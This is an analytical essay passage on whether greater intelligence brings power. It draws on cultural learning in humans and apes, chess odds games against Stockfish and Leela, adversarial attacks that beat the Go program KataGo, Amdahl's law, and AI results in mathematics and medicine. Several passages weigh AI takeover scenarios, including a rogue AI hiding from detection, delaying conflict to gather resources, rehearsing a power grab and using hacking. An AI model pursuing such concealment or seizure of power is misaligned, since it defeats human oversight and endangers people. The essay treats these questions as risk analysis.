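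A much better documented loss occurred among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the community had no kayaks, no bows and no fishing spears of the usual Inuit kind, and could not hunt caribou. They remembered the tools but could not make them. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their numbers grew. Nobody supposes that they had become less intelligent in the meantime. They lost the tools because the experts died, not simply because the community was small.

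### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

Apes have had as long as humans to accumulate a culture and have accumulated very little, so something about individual minds must also differ. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tried to identify the difference. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries or care centres, and to 105 German children aged two and a half, who were old enough to talk but hadn't been to school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests.

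Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward when its container moves, judging which of two amounts is larger, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social. In the social learning task, for example, the participant watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried it. These are the average percentages of correct responses:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
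|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues reason that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on both kinds of task. Instead, the children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. The researchers conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use these skills to acquire the other abilities that make adults so capable.

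The tie on physical tasks depends heavily on the stick task, which only 23 per cent of the children managed, against 74 per cent of the chimpanzees. On the other three causality tasks, where they had to find a reward from a noise or a shape, or choose a tool that would work, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would be closer to Pinker's view. The social gap also depends heavily on the social learning task, which had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20.

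The tests may also be too coarse to measure intelligence across species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports similar results for ravens. A test on which ravens do about as well as chimpanzees could easily miss a real difference between chimpanzees and children. No one disputes that adult humans outperform chimpanzees on physical problems, but the two sides disagree about how much of that lead is due to schooling and language.

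Even so, the social learning result rebuts the simplest version of the cultural explanation, that having a culture nearby is enough. The apes in the study had grown up in close contact with humans, who fed and cared for them, yet they solved only about one problem in ten after watching a demonstration. Boyd and colleagues themselves think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. They deny only that this is enough to explain human success.

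It is less clear what the crucial capacity is. Clarke and Heyes complain that Henrich never says exactly what "cultural learning" consists of, and that several of his examples, such as preferring to copy the majority or the successful, also occur in other animals. They suggest that children may acquire some of their skill at learning from others through culture, the way they learn to read. Tests on children who have been talking for a year can't rule this out.

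The hidden premise is therefore partly right. A difference between the individual minds of humans and other apes let humans accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge gave them most of their power.

### What an AI would inherit

This revised account may apply to machines rather well. A language model starts with much of what humans have written down, so its position is more like Amundsen's than Franklin's. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, so what one copy learns can be available to all of them, whereas a human expert has to train each apprentice separately. In Henrich's model, this amounts to setting α to zero, and a skill passed on without loss never declines, however few learners there are. An epidemic like the one after which the Polar Inuit lost their kayaks would not harm knowledge stored in a hundred data centres. But exact copies also share their mistakes. Skill improves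 in Henrich's model only because learners differ, so a million identical copies would preserve knowledge very well without necessarily adding much to it. It would not be hard for developers to create the needed differences by giving the copies different tasks and experiences.

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, compares two people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day for a pot of water. Bob is a person of average intelligence in 21st-century America who can order drinks from across the ocean, a power he got from other people's intelligence. Grace concludes that a machine with one human's intelligence and nothing else would get "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

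She accepts that an AI could read the internet, and guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. But some knowledge isn't written down. People also learn by imitating and working alongside others, and a factory embodies the knowledge of the engineers who designed it, even if its owner couldn't explain how it works. An AI might therefore need access to things like factories as well as to text.

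Grace's more original point is about scale. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to produce better weapons than a whole society can. This is a strong objection to stories about a single machine slightly above the human level, but a much weaker one to stories about a hundred thousand copies working together. Grace already makes an exception for an AI that operates on the scale of a society.

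### Does power follow intelligence among people?

If intelligence readily turned into power, the cleverest people should be running things. In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined many long-term studies and found that intelligence test scores correlate at about 0.56 with how much education people later get, but only about 0.2 with their income. In 2004 the psychologists Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership, which includes both who becomes a leader and how well they do, at 0.27 after adjusting for flaws in the data.

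A correlation of 0.2 means that intelligence accounts for 0.2², or 4 per cent, of the variation in income. Somebody who scores higher than about 98 per cent of people on the test will, on average, earn more than about 66 per cent of them, which is a useful advantage but far from dominance.

Grace uses rougher figures to argue that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than their voters. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and she knows of no reason why greater intelligence should eventually outweigh a shortage of all the others. An AI might begin without property, a vote or anyone's trust, and its owners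 would keep what it earned.

Income may understate what intelligence does, because clever people don't keep most of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the benefits of their innovations, and the rest went mainly to consumers. Many clever people also prefer mathematics to money or political office. Laws, contracts, police and elections also limit what clever people can take from others or do to them, and most people support these limits most of the time. An AI that worked within the same institutions would face similar limits, but the income of professors is little guide to what an AI could do if it could ignore those institutions.

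A more basic objection is that people all have much the same brain. Height is a poor guide to who is best among professional basketball players, but it still matters in basketball. Grace replies that the human range isn't so narrow. In chess, she notes, the gap between the best and worst human players may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random, and computers took from the 1950s to 1997 to get from amateur level to world champion. Her reply works for chess, where people differ in years of practice as well as talent. But weak correlations among people who share a language, a legal system and a species are an unreliable basis for predicting what happens when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

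### Beyond the human range

The ape comparison has one advantage over income statistics because it involves a large gap in intelligence and no institutions. Humans did not depend on gorillas to grant them rights or wages. The comparison shows that a difference between minds can, given time, put one species at another's mercy without the weaker side's consent. Russell's remark that humans outdo chimpanzees is enough for this purpose, even though no single scale measures by how much.

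It gives much less support to the idea that each further increase in intelligence brings a similar increase in power. Humans may have crossed a threshold at which they learned from each other well enough for knowledge to accumulate. A species below that threshold keeps only a few simple traditions, whereas humans, once past it, could get from stone axes to satellites with the same brains. On this reading, the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees reflects that one change, and a machine cleverer than us would not gain a comparable lead unless it crossed another threshold. Grace similarly suggests that small differences between human and ape brains may have mattered because they helped communication, which AI systems would not need to discover again. Perfect copying might be another such threshold, but there is no earlier case from which to judge how much power it would add.

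The comparison with other apes is also weak evidence of how quickly intelligence leads to dominance. Humans took tens of thousands of years to spread from Africa to almost every habitat on land, and for nearly all of that time they would have looked like clever but rather vulnerable animals. A machine that starts with humanity's recorded knowledge could skip much of this history, but it would still have to build or take over the mines, power stations and factories needed to apply that knowledge.

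A huge lead in intelligence has also not given humans power over everything less intelligent. Grace remarks that elephants do not rule gnats. Humans could exterminate gorillas within a few years, but they have been trying to get rid of rats, which are much less intelligent, for centuries. Rats breed fast, hide well and live on what people throw away, while gorillas are few, slow to reproduce and dependent on forests that humans can cut down. A more intelligent species' power over another therefore depends a great deal on the other species' traits. Humans are numerous and live almost everywhere, as rats do, but they are vulnerable in the way gorillas are because they rely on power grids and a few staple crops.

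## Chess with missing pieces: skill against material

Humans differ from gorillas and rats in so many ways that we can't learn from the comparison how large a disadvantage intelligence could overcome. Chess players can measure this more directly through an old custom called odds, in which the stronger player starts with some pieces missing. A parent might give a child odds of a queen and then play as well as possible. By varying the missing pieces and counting the wins, we can find how much material makes up for a given gap in skill.

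Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side starts with 39 points. Players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent. Masters are rated around 2200, and most grandmasters are above 2500. The formula is less reliable for very large gaps because hardly anyone plays such games.

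### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 titotal, the physicist who had answered Yudkowsky about the falling apple, played a series of odds games against the engine Stockfish 14. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. With equal material, the formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million. These were the results with pieces missing:

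| Missing from Stockfish's side | Points | Games | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 10 | 9 wins |
| Two bishops | 6 | 4 | 2 wins |
| Rook | 5 | about 50 | 1 win |
| Knight | 3 | a few | no wins |

He tried to avoid gross blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. With an extra queen, he began with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. Once both sides had lost their knights and bishops, he had 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with.

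A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, yet his win rate fell from about 50 per cent with two extra bishops to about 2 per cent with an extra rook. He explains that a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so in the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time he could use the extra rook, he had usually lost most of his lead.

The samples are small. Two wins in four games is compatible with a true win rate from about 7 to 93 per cent. The rook series stopped at his first win, which tends to make a player look stronger than he is. His rating came from an online conversion of his scores on a chess site. A larger problem is that Stockfish's programmers built it to find the move that works best against the best reply, not to beat an amateur from a lost position.

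### Engines trained to give odds

Volunteers who work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, have since built bots for that job, which play anyone on the free chess site Lichess. The first version, at the end of 2023, used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Later the volunteers trained new networks for odds games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* how they generate between 100,000 and 500,000 practice games in which a Leela network plays against networks that imitate human players. Kolby Mcgowan, another volunteer, adds that the two never swap colours. The new network therefore learns to play a piece down with one colour and like a human with the other.

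The bots passed a million games on 6 December 2025, about 70 per cent of them at queen odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. These are some of their results against strong players:

| Missing from Leela's side | Time for each player | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Knight | 1 hour, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin | 3½–4½ |
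| Rook | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters (average rating 2714) | 44½–14½ |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem (average rating 2166) | 22–9 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Weaker players at the same event | 2½–2½ |
| Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |
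| Queen | 3 minutes | Jaan Ehlvest | 3–1 |

Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, won only the first of his 16 games against Leela at knight odds. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that other top-50 players had won none of their 80 games against the same version and scored 4 per cent. Two months later Nakamura tried rook odds and lost again, by 9½ to 4½. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman) says he had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) relays Kaufman's account of a match that Ehlvest lost at full queen odds. Ehlvest was once the world's number five and still has a grandmaster's rating at 63. He thought he had lost mainly because he moved too fast.

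The Jerusalem tournament in November 2025 was a stricter test, with prize money, supervision and an hour and a half for each player. The rook-odds players had ratings roughly 1,000 points above titotal's, and they scored 29 per cent against Leela, which was moving at blitz speed on a home computer and playing up to a dozen of them at once. Every winner had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent on a Lichess measure that compares each move with Stockfish's choice, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Most of the field was aged between 12 and 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings do, so Leela may have done slightly better than it appears.

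*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize that the Leela Chess Zero project offered in March 2026. The first strong titled player to outscore its engine, Leela, over 30 blitz games would win $300, with Leela giving up its queen for a knight. International masters, the rank below grandmaster, did so badly in the first 300 games that the organisers added a second per move. Several grandmasters also failed. Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize after a losing first day. The next best, Felix Xie, scored 25 to Leela's 32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and the engine often blocked the position so that its opponent couldn't make progress without giving material back.

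The million games on Lichess are less informative than a sample that large could be, because people chose which handicaps to play and when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post that sorts games by handicap, time limit and rating, warns that people who start winning tend to stop or take on harder odds, while people who keep losing keep playing. Leela also moves quickly, which tempts people to do the same. One player accounted for more than a thousand games at a single handicap. The supervised matches are better evidence, though there are far fewer of them.

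titotal's result at queen odds now looks like a fact about Stockfish. Kaufman, a grandmaster aged 78, writes that he generally loses to Leela at queen odds in blitz and generally wins when he has more time. An amateur rated 1100 could hardly expect to win nine games in ten against it.

### Planning for mistakes

At queen odds every move loses against perfect play, so an engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing between moves. Suppose a quiet move gives it a 5 per cent chance of winning, while another move sacrifices a pawn to set a trap. Seven opponents in ten find the right reply, which lowers the engine's chance to 1 per cent. The other three miss it, which raises the chance to 60 per cent. Setting the trap therefore gives the engine an average chance of about 19 per cent (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 60). An engine that considers only the best reply rates the trap at 1 per cent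 and plays the quiet move.

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler also thinks that at knight odds, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often has to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing more pawns, to get any chance of winning.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) builds this into the engine's calculations. Leela looks ahead by exploring a tree of possible moves and replies. An ordinary search gives a growing share of its visits to whichever replies turn out best for the opponent, so the longer it runs, the more thoroughly it refutes its own traps. Joshi's version freezes each reply's share after a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move. A tempting blunder that had 30 per cent of the visits keeps that share, however bad it later proves to be. The engine's own moves still get the full search.

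Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The first column gives the number of positions searched before each move:

| Positions searched | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary method, searching 25 times as many positions made the engine play worse. The extra calculation was correct, but it assumed a different opponent from the one the engine faced. Step 5 of the argument from intelligence to power is that better plans bring more control, but this experiment shows that a plan can improve by one standard and still work less well in practice. More thinking helps a great deal when the planner has a realistic model of its opponent.

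However, such an engine depends on its opponent's mistakes. Someone who played perfectly with an extra queen would beat it every time, and an ordinary phone engine plays close enough to perfectly to do the same. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Ansari), a forum thread about the bots, Kaufman writes that the knight-odds bot almost never loses except to cheaters or because of an internet failure.

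### The changing price of a piece

An extra knight makes up for a smaller gap in skill when the players are weaker. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that it makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is close to international master level. A player rated 2400 can start without a knight and play evenly against one rated 1800, a gap of 600 points, and a player rated 1400 can do the same against one rated 1100. For an average eight-year-old, the knight is worth perhaps 50 points, because weak players lose pieces by accident so often that starting one ahead hardly matters.

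The project's own figures also vary. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) valued a point of material at roughly 70 rating points. After Jerusalem, the project estimated that a slow game would be fair at knight odds against an opponent rated about 2600, and at rook odds against one rated about 2400. By its revised values, a rook is worth only about one point more than a knight at the start of a game, so that point of material corresponds to about 200 rating points.

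The time control also matters, because more time helps the side with more material, which only has to avoid errors. Leela scored about 75 per cent against the top-50 grandmasters in blitz, a lead of 195 points by the Elo formula, so it performed at 2909. In the slow games at the same handicap it performed at 2321. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives early figures for knight odds in games of one minute plus a second a move, in which Leela won 178, drew 2 and lost none.

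In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objects that blitz results prove little, since it is far too easy to overlook something obvious in three minutes. Kaufman answers that titled players won't play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in long games, though he accepts that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in them. Whittington's objection is a good reason not to quote Nakamura's defeat as a measure of what skill can do against a careful opponent. But the Jerusalem players were careful and still lost more than half of the games in which they had an extra rook.

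### Superhuman Go programs and a ring of stones

In Go, by contrast, the weaker side won without extra material. Kellin Pelrine, an American one level below the top amateur rank, beat the program KataGo in 14 of 15 games, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023. He had learned a circular trap that another program discovered, but he had no computer's help during play. He made moves elsewhere on the board to draw KataGo's replies away from the trap, and said that a human opponent would easily have noticed it.

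KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with circular groups to its training. Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The second repair alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The repairs protected against some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers found other ways to win. They won 91 per cent of games against the developers' version, 81 per cent against the version from the nine rounds, and 78 per cent against the transformer. Most of the reliable attacks were new variations on the circular group.

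Nobody could have predicted from KataGo's rating that it would lose to Pelrine, an amateur, because the rating measures how it does against opponents who play normal Go. Elo ratings put all players on a single scale of skill, so a player who loses to an amateur must be the weaker of the two. That doesn't hold here, because KataGo also beats professionals, who beat Pelrine.

The Go attackers and the Leela odds engines both practised against a particular kind of opponent, or an imitation of one, until they had learned which mistakes to expect. Pelrine could then use what the Go program had found. The side that can study the other has an advantage that ratings and piece values don't measure.

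### From the board to the world

titotal's target was an analogy by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that the details don't matter because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal answered that he could, with an extra queen. There will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

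This still answers Miles's general rule, despite everything Leela has done since, because any engine missing enough pieces loses to a competent player. But titotal also hoped to show that a victory of brain over brawn is not obvious, and the later results weaken that point somewhat. Within about two years, volunteers using home computers and some rented machines turned queen odds from an easy win for an amateur into a hard blitz game for a grandmaster, with no change to the rules or the pieces. Anyone who had estimated the safe handicap from games against Stockfish would have set it far too low, and we have even less experience with opponents outside chess.

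Nobody knows what would correspond to a queen in a real conflict. titotal thinks it would have to be far more than a 30 per cent advantage in numbers, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. He lists secrets, new technology and betrayal among the real-world factors that favour the cleverer side but don't exist in chess. Russell contrasts Go with ordinary life, where the player sees little of the board and has to learn the rules. This suggests that people may also make more exploitable mistakes in ordinary life. If so, LeCun's remark that humans are terrible at chess would apply even more to politics or computer security. However, the AI would face the same uncertainty, whereas Leela has complete information about the board when it sets a trap.

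Chess also fixes the resources at the start. An engine can win material only by capturing it or promoting a pawn, and it can't delay the game to gather more pieces. The AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario does delay the conflict until it has more resources. In titotal's most favourable case for humanity, people catch a rogue AI early, while it still relies on them for electricity and servers. He points out that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm. This is true, but an AI that understood its position would try hard not to be caught at that stage. Whether people would catch it depends on how well it can hide and how well they can detect it, which has no counterpart in chess.

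Odds matches ban players from using engines, but people in a real conflict with an AI could use similar help. Organisers worry constantly about this kind of cheating, because a mediocre player with an extra knight and an ordinary engine would easily beat Leela. In a real conflict, people could work together and use other AI systems, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent but more controllable AI might help them defeat a much more intelligent rogue one. They would need AI systems that stayed on their side and enough resources left for the help to matter.

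Practice is harder to transfer from chess to a real conflict. Leela's developers could generate hundreds of thousands of games against imitation humans, and losing one did no harm. An AI planning to seize power could not start again so freely after a failure, because the attempt would alert its opponents. It might rehearse against simulated people, but the networks that imitate human chess players learned from an enormous archive of complete games, and there is no such archive of governments fighting an AI. An AI's developers, however, can test a copy of it as often as they like, as the Go researchers did with KataGo.

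## Mathematics and medicine: where thinking is the bottleneck

A chess programmer can test an idea by running thousands of games overnight, while someone with an idea for a drug may wait ten years to learn whether it works. Extra intelligence helps both, but it helps the programmer much more. This is why Pinker, on Aaronson's blog, denied that making scientists think a thousand times faster would speed up science a thousandfold. Faster thinking doesn't make particle accelerators or clinical trials produce data any sooner, and scientists need the data to know which theories to explore next.

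In his Popular Science article, Pinker had quoted a similar argument by Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist. Even if a superintelligent AI instantly thought of a faster processor to run on, somebody would still have to manufacture it. The factory would need enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world and very specialised equipment. Building and supplying it would take years, so the AI couldn't improve its hardware as fast as it could think of improvements.

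### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a job's time goes to steps that become *s* times faster, and the other steps stay as they were, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, of which thinking takes three. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, those three years shrink to about 26 hours, but the other seven remain. The programme is then 1/(0.7 + 0.0003), or about 1.4 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that. The share of time that goes to thinking matters far more than the speed of the thinker:

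| Share of the time spent thinking | Gain from thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times |

Vaccines are a striking case. In January 2020 Moderna's scientists settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. A designer a thousand times faster would have saved less than two days. (Two days were enough only because researchers had already spent years on vaccines against related viruses.)

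Amdahl's law assumes that people go through the same steps as before, but do some of them faster. Better thinking can also make steps unnecessary. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. Suppose researchers make one attempt after another at the same disease, each taking ten years with a one in ten chance of success. They will need ten attempts on average, or 100 years. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts each attempt to seven years and the average wait to 70, which is only 1.4 times faster. But if better thinking also raises the chance of success to one in two, they will need two attempts on average, or 14 years, a sevenfold gain. If every drug worked the first time, the wait would be seven years, a fourteenfold gain.

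In real programmes, though, many failures end early and companies test several drugs at once. When attempts run side by side, better choices would yield five times as many working drugs from the same number of trials, but the first would still take seven years. Either way, choosing better helps much more than choosing faster. Pinker wrote that finding true theories depends on the quality of an intelligence and not just its speed, so we can't infer from his remark about a thousandfold speed-up how much a better mind could do.

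### Can a designer outrun its factory?

Naam's second argument, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, starts from the assumption that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor about 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, because √2 is about 1.4. That successor could improve on itself by about 19 per cent, the next by about 9 per cent, and so on. The gains multiply to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2, so no successor would be more than twice as intelligent as the first AI.

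This ceiling depends on Naam's unstated assumption that each generation designs its successor from scratch in the same amount of time. Suppose instead that each generation builds on the work of earlier ones. If designing a mind of intelligence *I* takes *I*² units of work in total, and such a mind does *I* units of work a year, then intelligence rises by half a unit every year without limit. This growth never plateaus, but it isn't an explosion, since each year's gain is a smaller percentage than the last. Nobody knows whether the difficulty actually grows with the square of intelligence.

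Naam also points to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then uses those to design the next ones. This loop helped chips keep improving at a steady rate, but the rate did not rise sharply. Amdahl's law may explain why: faster processors sped up only part of the work, because the engineers still thought at the same speed. We can't infer from Intel's history what would happen if the engineers also doubled in speed.

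The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, agreed with Naam that self-improvement would start slowly. He imagined an AI that fills 10,000 computers and tries 1,000 improvements to itself, each of which needs ten hours of training and two of testing. Trying them one at a time would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. He still expected enormous changes, because computers would get cheaper, and within twenty years the same AI would fit on a single machine and could run everywhere. With a hundred copies of the equipment, the same round of improvements would take five days. AI companies now run thousands of agents at once, but training a new model takes far more computing power than running an existing one, so they can't test improvements on anything like that scale.

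Naam's factory limits only the improvements that need new chips. Developers have often made AI better through new training methods that run on the chips they already own. Testing these methods still takes time and electricity, but it doesn't require a new factory.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematics comes close to the bottom row of the table, because almost all of the work is thinking. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. The solution shows that it need not. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes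 infinite. OpenAI's proof makes this happen by applying a smooth outside force to the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

The Navier-Stokes question had been open for decades (Conover, 2026, *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on an unreleased model for 88 hours, at great expense. Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof after someone has rewritten it in a precise language, took another 17 hours (Cole, 2026, *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*). The search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by a single agent, and required no physical measurements of fluids.

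How much people contributed is in dispute. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that the equations can blow up without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described it in a blog post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). If Buckmaster is right about the first proof, the agents did the century of work after people had worked out where to look, which may have been the hardest part.

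Two other results from 2026 needed much less checking. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles with unit sides gives five. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

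The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Some of these rules never fold or flatten space near any point, and stretch volumes by the same factor everywhere. The conjecture was that any such rule can be undone by another rule that uses only addition and multiplication. By July 2026, people had used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample, which showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

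Brute force would fail because there are too many rules to try. A rule in three dimensions consists of three polynomials, and a polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has 120 coefficients. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3³⁶⁰ possible rules, a number with 172 digits. Like Pinker's objection to the sped-up Einstein, this count rules out only a blind search, and whoever or whatever found this counterexample did not search blindly.

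Mathematics suits machines for two reasons. A failed attempt costs only computing time, and a proof checker can tell a correct proof from a wrong one without waiting for the world. A company can therefore run thousands of attempts at once and throw away the failures. (It can also keep quiet about the problems on which every attempt failed, so the successes don't tell us how often the method works.)

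These results are strong evidence for step 4 of the argument from intelligence to power, that more intelligence brings more knowledge. They do little to support step 5, since proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations blow up doesn't let anyone control a river. But programming and computer security share the features that make mathematics easy to speed up. An attacker can test a break-in on a private copy of the target's software, fail a thousand times, and know immediately when an attempt works. Hacking is one of Bostrom's six superpowers, and Naam's factory does little to slow it down.

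### Diagnoses, drugs and an unexplained enzyme

Medicine contains both kinds of work. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases, where both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent, as Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026).

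This large gap comes from knowledge and reasoning alone. Specialists might have done better than generalists in their own fields. The simulation also returned test results at once, whereas in a hospital a biopsy takes days and a scan may have a waiting list. A better diagnostician can save some of that time by ordering fewer useless tests. Even with a correct diagnosis, a patient whose disease has no treatment still needs someone to develop one.

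Drug development has moved more slowly. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a protein to target in a fatal lung-scarring disease and then to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks that protein. The company had a candidate in about 18 months. More than four years later, in June 2025, it published results from a 71-patient trial in *Nature Medicine*. Over 12 weeks, patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but only 18 patients took that dose, and other drugs for this disease have looked good in small trials before.

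Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed clinical trials of AI-discovered drugs in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 per cent of the drugs succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, roughly the usual rate. The samples were small, but if the pattern holds, AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates but not yet at identifying which protein to target, and many trials fail because the drug targets the wrong one.

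Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, fits this reading. Its designers used software that combines physical simulation with machine learning, and in December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that the pill had succeeded in two large phase 3 trials. An earlier drug had already shown that blocking the same protein relieves psoriasis, so the designers needed a better molecule, not a new theory of the disease. The sevenfold gain in the example above requires machines that are right about the disease as well as the molecule.

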